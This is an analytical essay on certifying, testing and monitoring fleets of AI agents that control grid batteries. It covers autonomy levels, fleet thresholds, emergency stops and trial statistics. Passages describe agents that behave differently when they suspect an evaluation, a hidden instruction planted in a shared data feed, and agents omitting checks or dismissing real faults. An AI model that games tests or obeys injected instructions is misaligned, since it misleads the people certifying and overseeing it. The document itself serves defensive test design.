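*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for certifying agents by how independently they act. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult its user before every step, or give high autonomy to an agent that can only use a calculator by letting it run all day unsupervised.

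Their five levels describe the user's role. They illustrate the levels with an agent that researches an economic question, but the table applies them to an agent that runs a home battery.

| Level | User's role | What a home-battery agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggest a charging time when the owner asks for one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning with the owner, who can edit the plan or take over at any time |
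| 3 | Consultant | Make and carry out the plan, asking about preferences; the owner can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Run the battery, asking only when it is stuck or before actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Run the battery alone; the owner can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will stay at or below that level. An independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's specifications or environment, with a quicker review for minor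 changes.

This would help an operator establish an agent's control authority, and the renewal rule suits software that changes often. But the levels describe the relationship between an agent and its user, and a power grid is also affected by everyone else's agents. A level 4 certificate would be the same for one home battery as for 200,000. Lowering the level might not help much. If 200,000 owners receive the same request on their phones at six o'clock and most of them tap "yes", the jump on the grid will be almost the same as it would be without their approval.

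Feng and colleagues discuss systems of several agents, but they focus on whether the agents can work together. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. They do not consider the case where thousands of agents react alike without ever communicating.

The certificate would be more useful for infrastructure if its description of the agent's surroundings also included the number of similar agents connected and their total power. Growth beyond that number would then require renewal, even if nobody had altered the software.

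### Small agents that escape a size threshold

Suppose an operator requires a certificate for any agent that controls at least 1 megawatt. A supplier installs agents in 200,000 homes, each controlling 5 kilowatts of battery power. Every agent is 200 times too small to need a certificate. At six in the evening the price of electricity jumps, and all the batteries start to discharge:

200,000 × 5 kW = 1,000,000 kW = 1 GW

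If they all start within ten seconds, the grid gains 100 megawatts every second. Now suppose that each agent waits for a random time of up to 15 minutes. The average change becomes

1,000 MW ÷ 15 minutes ≈ 67 MW a minute

When batteries start at random times, their total output rises steadily. About 13,300 start in a typical minute, and chance usually shifts that minute's total by no more than about 1 megawatt. The average owner waits seven and a half minutes and sells about 0.6 kilowatt-hours less at the high price. If that price is 30 cents above normal, the delay costs the owner less than 20 cents.

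The delay slows the change but does not make it smaller. A grid that cannot absorb an extra gigawatt within 15 minutes also needs a cap on the fleet's total response. Batteries that were charging when the price jumped would each swing by 10 kilowatts, doubling the change.

A threshold for the whole fleet would catch these agents. If the operator holds 1,000 megawatts of reserve and allows any one fleet to change its power quickly by up to a tenth of that, the limit is 100 megawatts, or 20,000 homes. The supplier would need one certificate for the design, as inverter manufacturers do, rather than one for each home. The German retrofit's exemption for small systems would have exempted all of these batteries.

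Suppliers could try to stay below a fleet threshold by splitting their agents among several brands. The operator should therefore count all agents that share a model, prompt or data feed as one fleet, regardless of brand. This rule would still miss unrelated suppliers whose agents all follow the same published price. In that case, it may be easier to change the price signal, for example by having new prices take effect at slightly different times for different groups of homes.

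### What security agencies already recommend

Government security agencies have published much advice about agents, but none of it is binding. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of infrastructure unless a person is involved. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They expect language models to be used mainly in business networks, on data exported from the control system, and simpler predictive models to be used closer to the equipment. They also note that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology.

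The joint guidance of May 2026 is more restrictive about agents in general. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to give them more access and independence in stages. An agent that orders hydropower units to halt, as the one in Xinchang did, would be hard to reconcile with this advice, although no Chinese agency helped write it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes the NCSC's three kinds of human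 oversight: a person approves each action in advance, a person watches and can intervene, or nobody reviews the actions. For riskier uses, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible and to monitor the agent as it works.

This advice is sound for an organisation that runs its own agents, but it barely addresses fleets with many owners. The December guidance mentions cascading failure only briefly, as a risk of linking actions more tightly. The May guidance goes further and describes agents that keep handing one another unclear tasks until they exhaust a system's resources, but those agents all belong to a single system. It comes closest to addressing fleets with many owners when it recommends testing agents with and without other agents present.

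Advice to confine agents to low-risk tasks can still allow a dangerous fleet. Two hundred thousand households could each correctly judge that charging one home battery is low-risk, yet their agents could together shift a gigawatt of demand at the same time.

### Required behaviour during and after a disturbance

Like inverter standards, the requirements below specify how an agent must behave rather than how it is designed. They use home batteries as an example. The numbers are illustrative, and an operator would have to set its own after studying its grid.

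An agent first needs a defined operating range:

> The agent does not disconnect its battery or change the inverter's protective settings while the grid frequency is between 49 and 51 hertz, or for ten seconds after any voltage drop begins.

An inverter can respond to a fault within a fraction of a second, before an agent built on a language model can read the alarm. CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of control systems. The agent should therefore not interfere with the inverter's automatic response. Otherwise, it might mistake a short voltage drop for a broken inverter and restart it, which would undo the benefit of ride-through. The range of conditions should also cover the information the agent receives, including missing readings and alarms in unfamiliar wording, because changing only the layout greatly changed some agents' choices in experiments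 by Ezaki and colleagues. But if the range is too wide, the agent may keep operating in conditions that nobody has tested.

The agent's response should also be graded:

> For each cent by which the price rises, the agent reduces charging by 10 percent of the battery's rated power.

With 200,000 batteries, a one-cent price rise then reduces demand by 100 megawatts. If every agent instead stopped charging at the same price, demand could fall by the full gigawatt. The droop response that replaced Germany's single limit at 50.2 hertz uses the same idea.

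A graded response can still make prices unstable if it is too strong for the market. Suppose that each 100-megawatt fall in demand lowers the next price by half a cent. If the price rises by chance to 1 cent above normal, the agents' response takes it to 0.5 cents below, then 0.25 cents above, and the disturbance fades. With 600,000 of the same agents, the response is three times as strong, so the price goes from 1 cent above normal to 1.5 cents below, then 2.25 cents above, and the swings grow until the batteries reach their limits. The agents behave as certified in both cases, so a certificate that fixes the slope should also state the largest fleet for which that slope is safe.

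Agents must also return gradually after an outage:

> After an outage, each agent waits a random time of up to 15 minutes and then raises its power by no more than 10 percent of the rated value per minute.

This prevents the yo-yo effect that worried German engineers and the rush of simultaneous retries that prolonged the AWS outage. When the random delay works, the fleet's power rises by at most 67 megawatts a minute, with or without the ramp limit. If a programming error makes every agent pick the same delay, the ramp limit still holds the rise to 100 megawatts a minute. An owner who wants to charge first while power is cheap has a reason to remove the delay. The rule must also leave the inverter's response to a falling frequency unchanged, because that response has to be immediate.

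### Required behaviour when information fails or the operator intervenes

An agent needs a safe default for when its data or communications fail:

> If its price or control signal is more than five minutes old, the agent keeps the battery's power at its current level for ten minutes, then shifts over the next half hour to a schedule stored in the battery.

CISA and its partners recommend that AI-enabled systems fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators set thresholds for when this happens. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. This second approach works for one agent in an office, but a failed price feed could make 200,000 agents uncertain in the same minute, and no supplier has enough staff to answer them all. If stopping meant going to zero power, the whole fleet would also change its output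 at once.

Holding the present power avoids that jump, but only until the battery runs out. A battery with 10 kilowatt-hours left lasts two hours at 5 kilowatts. Old data can also look new to the agents. If a faulty server keeps putting the current time on yesterday's price, they will never switch to their default. A laboratory should test for this as well as for a broken connection.

The operator also needs a way to restrain agents when it can see a problem that they cannot:

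> When the infrastructure operator sends a power limit, the agent complies within thirty seconds and stays within the limit until it expires, even if the agent's owner or any document instructs otherwise.

A low national price may encourage every home on a street to charge its battery while the street's transformer is close to overheating. The operator knows the transformer's condition, but the agents probably don't. Each battery's own controller should enforce the charging limit. An instruction in the agent's prompt would be weak protection, because the agent could misread it or an attacker could override it. Turner reports that the NCSC also advises against relying on prompts alone.

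Giving the operator this power creates a new common cause of failure. A mistaken limit, or one sent by an attacker with stolen credentials, could change the whole fleet's output at once. Cryptographic signatures, which ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend for commands, would make forgery harder but would not catch an operator's mistake. Batteries should therefore also apply their ramp limits to the operator's orders, except in a declared emergency.

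An operator could also use limits unfairly, for instance to favour its own battery programme. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a similar conflict on digital platforms, where AI agents act through their users' accounts. In its economic model, a platform that can block agents at will discourages useful investment, while an unrestricted right to use agents exposes other people to some of the risks. The paper proposes that platforms should not be able to refuse certified agents merely because they are automated, provided the agents meet conditions such as user authorisation, audit records and respect for rate limits. A grid operator could similarly publish its reasons for limiting agents and apply them equally to its own agents.

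### Permissions, identity and records

Permissions set the outer limit of what an agent can do if its other safeguards fail:

> The agent's credentials let it read the home's meter and charge or discharge the battery at up to 5 kilowatts. Any other command fails and is logged.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and never letting agents change their own permissions. They illustrate the danger of broader permissions with an agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

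Some of their other advice could create a new danger for a fleet. They recommend that a central system check an agent's identity and authorisation at every request, and the NCSC favours credentials that expire quickly. Both measures limit the damage from a stolen credential. But if the central system fails, every agent that depends on it loses control of its battery at about the same time, much as servers lost their leases in the AWS outage. The battery should be able to follow its stored schedule without further authorisation.

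Finally, the operator must be able to tell which agent did what:

> Every command carries the agent's identity and the versions of its model and prompt. The supplier can produce the agent's inputs and commands for any hour of the past 90 days within one day.

CISA and its partners advise giving AI systems a logged identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The May guidance also recommends keeping a register of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. An operator with a fleet of agents can also use the register to count how many share a model and find them all when one misbehaves.

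Records have limits, though. Agents' logs are long and repetitive, so useful evidence is hard to find. Household electricity records can show when people are at home, so the supplier must restrict who sees them. If agents' clocks disagree by several seconds, their records cannot show which agent acted first, which may be the main question after a fast failure.

### Stopping agents without causing a disturbance

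British advice, according to Turner, is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately. That may mean cutting their network access and their connection to the underlying AI model as well as stopping the program. The advice suits a company whose agent has begun deleting files. Three American agencies listed ten voluntary practices for such emergencies in October 2026, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

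An emergency stop could destabilise the grid. If 200,000 home batteries are supplying a gigawatt at the evening peak and all of them switch off, the grid loses the output of a large power station. The old inverter rules created this kind of risk by requiring small generators to disconnect.

The conflict arises partly because "stop the agent" can mean either that the software sends no more commands or that the battery's power falls to zero. Cutting off the software is usually urgent, but the power can often change slowly. The table compares three ways of withdrawing the fleet.

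| Method | What happens to the gigawatt | Best suited to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | It disappears within seconds | One agent, a small group, or a fleet doing severe harm | The stop uses up the reserve |
| Staged withdrawal | It falls by 50 megawatts a minute if 10,000 agents stop each minute | A fleet with a fault that is not urgent | The last agents keep running for almost 20 minutes |
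| Handover to a simple controller | It stays level at first, then changes gradually | Most faults in the agent's software or data | The controller keeps a harmful setting or shares the fault |

Handover seems the best default. The agent immediately loses its authority to control the battery, as the NCSC wants, and a simple program in the battery holds power at its present level before moving to the stored schedule. CISA and its partners already recommend returning to conventional automation, but they don't consider what happens when thousands of systems do so at the same time. The program should not depend on the agent's data feed, cloud service or supplier's server, because a single failure could then disable both the program and the agent. It should also reject any setting outside the battery's certified range.

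Some emergencies leave no time for a gradual change. If an attacker makes the batteries switch between full charge and full discharge every ten seconds, each switch causes a 2-gigawatt swing on the grid. Disconnecting the batteries would lose a gigawatt once, which is less harmful than letting the swings continue. Handing the batteries over to the simple controllers would also end the swings, but only if the attacker has not reached those controllers too. If that is in doubt, the operator should disconnect the batteries.

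Manual control is a limited fallback, and it is impossible for a fleet of 200,000 home batteries. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The blog took this figure from an industry coalition's report, so it is only a rough indication. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

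The operator should work out in advance how much of each fleet it can stop at once. With 600 megawatts of free reserve, it could stop at most 120,000 of the batteries when all are discharging at full power. Stopping that many would leave no reserve for a second fault, so the safe number is smaller. It also changes through the day with the reserve and with what the batteries are doing.

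## Testing one agent and then many before connection

A rule that agents must return gradually after an outage protects the grid only if the agents follow it, so somebody has to test them before they connect. Laboratories already have a detailed procedure for testing inverters. Much of it would work for agents, but it tests one device at a time and relies on that device responding the same way every time.

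### How laboratories test an inverter

IEEE 1547.1 (IEEE, 2020), the test standard for the revised interconnection rules, divides testing into stages. The type tests are the longest stage. A testing agency runs them on one or more samples with identical hardware, software and firmware, and records the version of each. The results also cover other products of the same design with between half and twice the tested unit's power rating. If a sample fails and the manufacturer modifies it, the agency decides which earlier tests to repeat. In a 2019 presentation, Narang cited UL's estimate that certifying one inverter model under the older Supplement SA produces more than 700 test files.

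Production tests are much shorter, but every unit has to pass them. The manufacturer checks that the unit trips when voltage or frequency crosses its limits, and records the settings, serial number and firmware version.

The design evaluation is a desk study that engineers usually carry out before the equipment reaches the site. They confirm that the unit has passed its type tests and that its settings meet the utility's requirements, and they list anything that still needs testing on site. After installation, somebody checks the equipment and its settings against the design.

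The commissioning test comes last. For a fully certified unit, it may involve only a visual inspection and a check of the switch that isolates the unit from the grid. An installation built from parts that each meet only some of the rules also needs tests to show that the parts work together. IEEE acknowledges that type and commissioning tests may not predict exactly how a system will perform in the field.

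### A ride-through test, step by step

The low-voltage ride-through test shows how exact these procedures are. The version for Category III, the most demanding of the three categories, goes as follows:

1. The laboratory connects the inverter to a programmable power source that stands in for the grid. It disables the inverter's low-voltage trip settings, because this test measures what the inverter can withstand. A separate test covers tripping.
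2. The inverter runs at more than 90 percent of its rated power for at least five seconds, while the source supplies 88 to 100 percent of normal voltage.
3. Within two cycles (a thirtieth of a second), the source drops below 5 percent of normal voltage and stays there for one second. The inverter must stop supplying power without tripping.
4. The source moves to a voltage of up to 50 percent until ten seconds after the dip began. The inverter may remain paused but must not trip.
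5. The source rises to between 50 and 70 percent until 20 seconds after the dip began. The inverter has 0.4 seconds to resume, and must then supply at least 80 percent of its earlier current.
6. The laboratory repeats steps 2 to 5 twice more without a break, then holds the voltage near normal for two minutes.
7. The laboratory runs the whole sequence again at between 25 and 50 percent of rated power. If the inverter has three phases, the dips must affect all three together, at least one pair and at least one single phase.

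One run of steps 2 to 6 takes a little over three minutes. Two national laboratories, one Canadian and one American, tried the procedure on two commercial inverters built to older rules and published the results as *Commercial PV Inverter IEEE 1547.1 Ride-Through Assessments* (2021). The American laboratory's inverter rode through every dip. The Canadian one rode through a dip on one phase but tripped when the dip affected phases A and B together, or all three. In further runs it failed again on A and B but passed on B and C and on C and A. The standard allows a laboratory to test only one pair, so the inverter could have passed or failed that part of the test depending on which pair the laboratory chose.

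The choice of voltages also affected the results. The standard lets the laboratory choose any value within each range, and when the researchers chose values at random, the Canadian inverter tripped during a dip on B and C that it had previously survived. They recommend that the next version of the standard fix the voltages. Laboratories' results would then agree, but a supplier could tune its product to the published values. Suppliers of agents would be more tempted to do this, because they can train a model on a published test. A laboratory should probably use some fixed cases, so that results are comparable, and some secret ones.

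### What carries over to agents

These stages suit agents well. In a type test, a simulated grid could replace the programmable power source, and the laboratory would judge the agent by what it did with the battery. The laboratory would record the versions of the agent's model, prompt and tools, as it now records firmware versions. The design evaluation would examine the agent's permissions and count the agents from the same fleet already on the local network. At commissioning, an engineer would confirm that commands reach the right equipment in the right units, much as a trading venue's conformance test checks an algorithm's messages. Production tests matter less because copies of software are identical, although a supplier that runs the agent on its own computers can change it after the test.

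The standard for testing inverters requires the laboratory to perform each low-voltage trip test five times, which is enough for a device with a fixed control law. But an agent that fails one time in a hundred would pass all five trials 95 percent of the time.

Inverter tests also need few test points. In *Grid connection requirements and test procedures*, Geibel, Arnold and Degner describe how German laboratories checked the droop response that replaced the 50.2-hertz limit. The laboratories held the frequency at six values between 50.00 and 51.20 hertz for at least 30 seconds each and measured the inverter's output. An inverter that responds correctly at all six will almost certainly respond correctly in between. A few test points don't give the same assurance about an agent, since Ezaki and colleagues reversed one model's usual choice just by changing the layout of a status report.

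These differences are a good reason to put as much of the required behaviour as possible into the battery's own controller. A ramp limit in fixed code needs only an ordinary type test, and it holds whatever the agent decides. The laboratory can then run its long statistical tests only on the decisions left to the agent.

### Scores on power engineering tasks

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents do the work of power engineers. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) includes 41 types of task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit, setting a protective relay, scheduling a battery and judging whether a plant complies with a ride-through rule. The agent reads a task file and writes a solution file, which a program checks by recalculating the physics. A solution that breaks any operating limit scores zero, and any other solution scores up to 1 depending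 on how close it comes to the best one known. The agent's explanation does not affect the score.

The benchmark has public cases and hidden ones, which a generator creates from a secret number by varying details such as the network data, the weather or the location of a fault. Anyone can inspect the generator, but only whoever holds the number knows which cases it will produce. A certification laboratory could use the same method to publish its rules without revealing the test cases.

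Trashchenkov tested three agents in June 2026, giving each one public and one hidden case of every type.

| Agent | Model | Public cases within all limits | Hidden cases within all limits | Mean score, public | Mean score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39 of 41 | 40 of 41 | 0.951 | 0.973 |

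Cheaper and more widely available models did worse. On the public cases, four of them scored between 0.66 and 0.93 inside OpenCode, and between 0.44 and 0.85 inside Aider, a program designed for editing code. GLM-4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.44. A certificate for a model alone would therefore be little guide to how an agent built on it performs. The mistakes included a fault current a thousand times too small, battery schedules that broke the limits on stored energy, and a reversed ride-through verdict.

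All three agents in the main test failed one storage-scheduling task in the same way, a small example of the shared errors that make fleets dangerous. On another task, all three gave the same correct answer, but the checking program marked it wrong because the program contained an error about which sensors on a line register a fault. The benchmark's reference solution used the same code and had the same error, so the two had always agreed. A certification laboratory could make this mistake with its own simulator, so it should check the simulator against independent calculations.

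PowerAgentBench, an earlier benchmark from a project at Harvard's engineering school, also combines public and hidden cases with automatic checks. Trashchenkov calls it the closest earlier effort and aims to cover more kinds of task with the newer benchmark. That benchmark is still limited because its networks have only a few connection points, each agent attempted each case once, and no task requires an agent to operate professional grid software.

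### Two agents study a Texas battery

*AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, November 2026) gave two agents a larger job with real simulation software. The agents, both running on Grok 4.7, examined a proposed 133-megawatt battery and a 130-megawatt data centre that would share a grid connection. The grid was a public, synthetic model of Texas with 2,000 buses, or connection points. One agent simulated the whole grid using averaged voltages, and the other simulated a small area in finer detail, following the waveform within each cycle.

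Before simulating any fault, the agents wrote 15 pass criteria to a file. They computed a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Their instructions were never to loosen a criterion, to log every attempt, and to stop and report when blocked.

The first agent ran 44 cases on the full grid, and in every one at least one generator lost synchronism, meaning it fell out of step with the rest. The researchers repeated 15 cases without the project's battery and data centre, and the same generators lost synchronism in 13 of them, which suggests that the project didn't cause those failures. The study found two problems with the project itself. When demand on the grid was light, the battery drew reactive power during voltage dips instead of helping to support the voltage. After long faults, the data centre took more than five seconds to resume its normal demand, longer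 than the two seconds the Texas rule allows.

The researchers list ten errors. The agents' own checks caught two, such as a data file with two columns of values swapped. An agent reported a third, and a review of one report exposed a fourth. The researchers caught the other six while supervising the agents. In one of these, an agent dismissed a real runaway in the simulated grid as a numerical glitch. In another, a change meant to speed up the simulation produced a voltage collapse that was not real. An agent also left a set of 220 checks out of its first report.

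The work took 3.8 days from the first message to the final report. To supervise it, the researchers sent at least 63 messages, 38 of them routine check-ins with the first agent. Their original rule for stopping a simulation produced false alarms, so they replaced it on 1 November, and the test they used for the lost-synchronism criterion differs from the text in the fixed file. The file did not prevent this change, but it made the change visible. An independent laboratory should hold such a file, because here the same people wrote the criteria and reviewed the results.

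An agent's skill at such a study is weak evidence that it can control equipment safely. If an agent mistakes a real runaway for a glitch during a study, its supervisors have to rerun the work, but the same mistake in a control room could leave a failing generator connected. Supervisors who exchange a few dozen messages with an agent over four days can catch many errors, but they could not do the same for an agent that acts every few seconds. A control agent also needs separate tests of whether it stays within its permissions, obeys a power limit and behaves safely when its data stops arriving, none of which the benchmark or the Texas study examined.

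### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

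| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 41 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row matches the best record on Trashchenkov's hidden cases. Even if those cases were representative of an engineer's work, 41 successes could not rule out a failure rate of one task in fifteen.

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. If each trial were as long as the ride-through test, running 30,000 in a row would take 68 days, but a hundred simulators working in parallel could finish in under a day. This many trials is practical only in simulation, because serious disturbances are rare on a real grid.

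All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 300 times. The total is 30,000, but if the agent misreads a particular alarm, it will probably misread it in most of the 300 runs that contain it, and if it reads the alarm correctly once, the next 299 runs add little. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent trials that the results are worth:

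effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and c is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m = 300 and c = 0.5, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 200 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5 percent instead of 0.01 percent. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the runs are equivalent to only 100 trials. This is a realistic concern because the agents' choices did not vary at all in more than half of the test versions that Ezaki and colleagues examined.

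A laboratory should therefore prioritize new scenarios over repeats. The scenarios must also resemble the conditions the agent will meet. Testing an agent on thirty thousand calm afternoons doesn't show how it will behave in a storm, so the laboratory should set a separate requirement and publish a separate bound for each kind of disturbance.

### From one agent to ten thousand

A low failure rate for one agent does not show that a fleet is safe. Let N agents face the same event, and let Xᵢ equal 1 if agent i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent fails with probability p, so each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two agents' failures is r, each pair has covariance rp(1 − p).

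The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N agents and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the total number of failures has variance

Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The term in square brackets has the same form as the correction for repeated trials, because both measure how much a group of similar results differs from a group of independent ones.

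Take 10,000 agents that each fail in 1 percent of events. The mean is 100 failures per event, whatever the correlation.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |
| 1 | 995 |

With independent agents, an operator can expect between 70 and 130 failures almost every time. A correlation of 0.01 makes the spread ten times wider. Tests of single agents cannot detect this correlation because they measure p but not r. Tests of small groups barely detect it either. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation is only 4 percent larger than for independent agents in a group of ten, and 41 percent larger in a group of a hundred.

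Even an accurate value of r doesn't tell an operator what it most needs to know, which is how likely the whole fleet is to fail at once. Two fleets of 10,000 agents can both have a mean of 100 failures per event and a correlation of about 0.01, yet fail very differently. In one, about 200 agents fail in half of all events and none fail in the other half. In the other, failures are nearly independent except in roughly one event in 10,000, when every agent fails. That event could black out a region, whereas the first fleet's failures would only be a nuisance. A laboratory that relied on chance would need about 30,000 trials of the whole second fleet to have a 95 percent chance of seeing all its agents fail together. It is much more efficient to work out what could make every agent fail and then deliberately create those conditions in a test.

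### Designing a fleet test

No published procedure seems to test a fleet of AI agents before it connects to a grid. The design proposed below is based on the arithmetic above. Its numbers are illustrative and use the earlier example of 200,000 home batteries of five kilowatts each.

The laboratory first needs a simulated grid and market that respond to the agents. When the batteries charge, the price must rise, the local transformers must warm, and the agents must receive the new readings. Playing back recorded prices would hide any instability that the agents create.

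Control engineers have tools for studying such loops. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents software for modelling many agents that react to one shared signal and whose combined actions shape the next signal. The software estimates whether the gap between two copies of the system that start in different states shrinks, on average, at each step. If it shrinks by at least a constant factor each time, the system settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. In the earlier example of agents that respond to a price, the gap would shrink with 200,000 agents and grow with 600,000. Nazarov and colleagues designed the software mainly to assess fairness, and it represents agents as simple probabilities, so a laboratory would still have to test the real agents.

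The laboratory would then run several fleets through the same events: one of identical copies of the agent, one that mixes it with agents built on other models, and one that adds the agents already connected to the grid. Since models from different companies share many errors, the laboratory should not assume the mixed fleets will do better. It should also run every event with simple controllers in place of the agents. Without such comparison runs, readers of the Texas study could have blamed the battery for failures that happened anyway.

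The events should be common shocks, which reach every agent at once. The laboratory could make the price jump, freeze the price feed while its time stamps keep advancing, change the feed's layout, cut off the AI model and restore it for everyone at the same moment, or put a hidden instruction into a shared weather report. The laboratory should also vary the time of day, the batteries' charge and the free reserve, and combine some of the shocks, since a lost data feed matters most when the grid is already short of power.

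The pass criteria should apply to the whole system, and the laboratory should fix them before the first run.

| What the laboratory measures | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Change in the fleet's total power | No more than 100 megawatts in any minute |
| Reserve that the fleet uses up | No more than half of what is free |
| Price swings after a shock | Each smaller than the one before |
| Load on local transformers | Above the rated value for no more than five minutes |

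A fleet can fail these criteria even if every agent follows its own rules. Under the graded response suggested earlier, if all the batteries are charging and the price rises by three cents, 200,000 agents cut demand by 300 megawatts at once, three times the limit. Testing a single agent would not reveal this problem. The operator could solve it by certifying a smaller fleet or making the agents respond more slowly.

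Deliberate shocks also reduce the number of trials needed. If the fleet meets every criterion in 300 varied runs of one shock, the chance that it fails any criterion when that shock occurs is probably below 1 percent. For a shock that happens about once a year, this means less than one breach a century on average. Ten kinds of shock would need 3,000 runs. The result covers only the shocks that somebody thought of testing, and the German engineers who wrote the 50.2-hertz rule did not foresee the shock relevant to it.

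Running the real agents would still be expensive. With 1,000 live agents that each make 20 decisions per run, 3,000 runs require 60 million decisions by AI models, and the full fleet of 200,000 would require 200 times as many. German inverter certification suggests a way to reduce the cost. According to Geibel and colleagues, a manufacturer must check a simulation model of its inverter against laboratory measurements before a certification body issues the certificate. An agent's supplier could likewise provide a simplified model of how the agent responds, and the laboratory could run 200,000 copies of it cheaply. Because the simplified model might leave out a quirk that would make all the real agents fail, the laboratory should compare it with live agents on shocks that the supplier did not use to build it.

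### Products that behave differently under test

Tests are useful only if the product behaves the same way afterwards. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the following year's diesel models without an explanation.

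A dishonest supplier could do the same with an agent, but an agent might also learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model it tested often considered that it might be in an evaluation. Such a model may still behave exactly as it would in real use, but the laboratory cannot be sure of that from the test alone. More trials of the same kind would not help, because an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass 30,000 of them without a failure.

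Grid simulations may be easy for an agent to recognise. The synthetic Texas grid, for example, is public and may be in a model's training data. A laboratory can remove some of the clues by using realistic names, imperfect readings and long uneventful periods. It can also run the agent in "shadow mode", in which the agent receives live data from a real site and a computer records its commands without carrying them out. The laboratory can then compare the agent's decisions in shadow mode with those it made in the simulator. However, the agent may notice that the grid does not react to its commands.

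Measuring a fleet in the field without warning is the closest equivalent of driving the car on the road. The operator could send the fleet a real power limit and check that the batteries complied within thirty seconds. It should use its own meters rather than the supplier's records, since software that cheats in a test can also write a false log. Suppliers also have a reason not to cheat if they know a check could come at any time.

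Staged connection limits the damage if the tests were misleading. The operator could admit 1,000 home batteries, then 10,000, then 50,000, moving to the next stage only after the fleet has responded correctly to a set number of real disturbances. At every stage, the fleet's total power must be small enough for the free reserve to cover if all the agents do the wrong thing together. To judge the results, the operator should count disturbances, not individual responses. If 1,000 agents respond correctly to 30 disturbances, they produce 30,000 good responses, but the fleet has passed only 30 trials, which leaves a 95 percent upper bound of about 10 percent on the chance that the agents fail together in the next disturbance.

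## Checking agents after connection, when models and settings change

An agent can pass its tests, behave well for months and then change. Power grid records show that even inverters, which are much simpler, often behave differently in service than their certification would suggest. Some certified inverters have misread a fault, others have run for years on the wrong settings, and updates have changed how rooftop units already in use behave.

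### The Blue Cut fire of 2016

On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in southern California's Cajon Pass spread towards a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits in a day. The most serious, at 11:45 a.m., lasted about 0.04 seconds, and the line's protection cleared it normally, but solar plants across the region still cut their output by 1,178 megawatts. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that the plants' inverters had reacted to the fault in three ways, although it had not cut any of the plants off from the grid.

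| What the inverters did | Approximate loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tripped | 700 MW | They misread the frequency as below 57 hertz |
| Paused, then returned to full output over about two minutes | 450 MW | Voltage fell below 90 percent of normal |
| Began to pause, then tripped | 100 MW | Their protection detected too much direct current, for reasons still unknown in 2017 |

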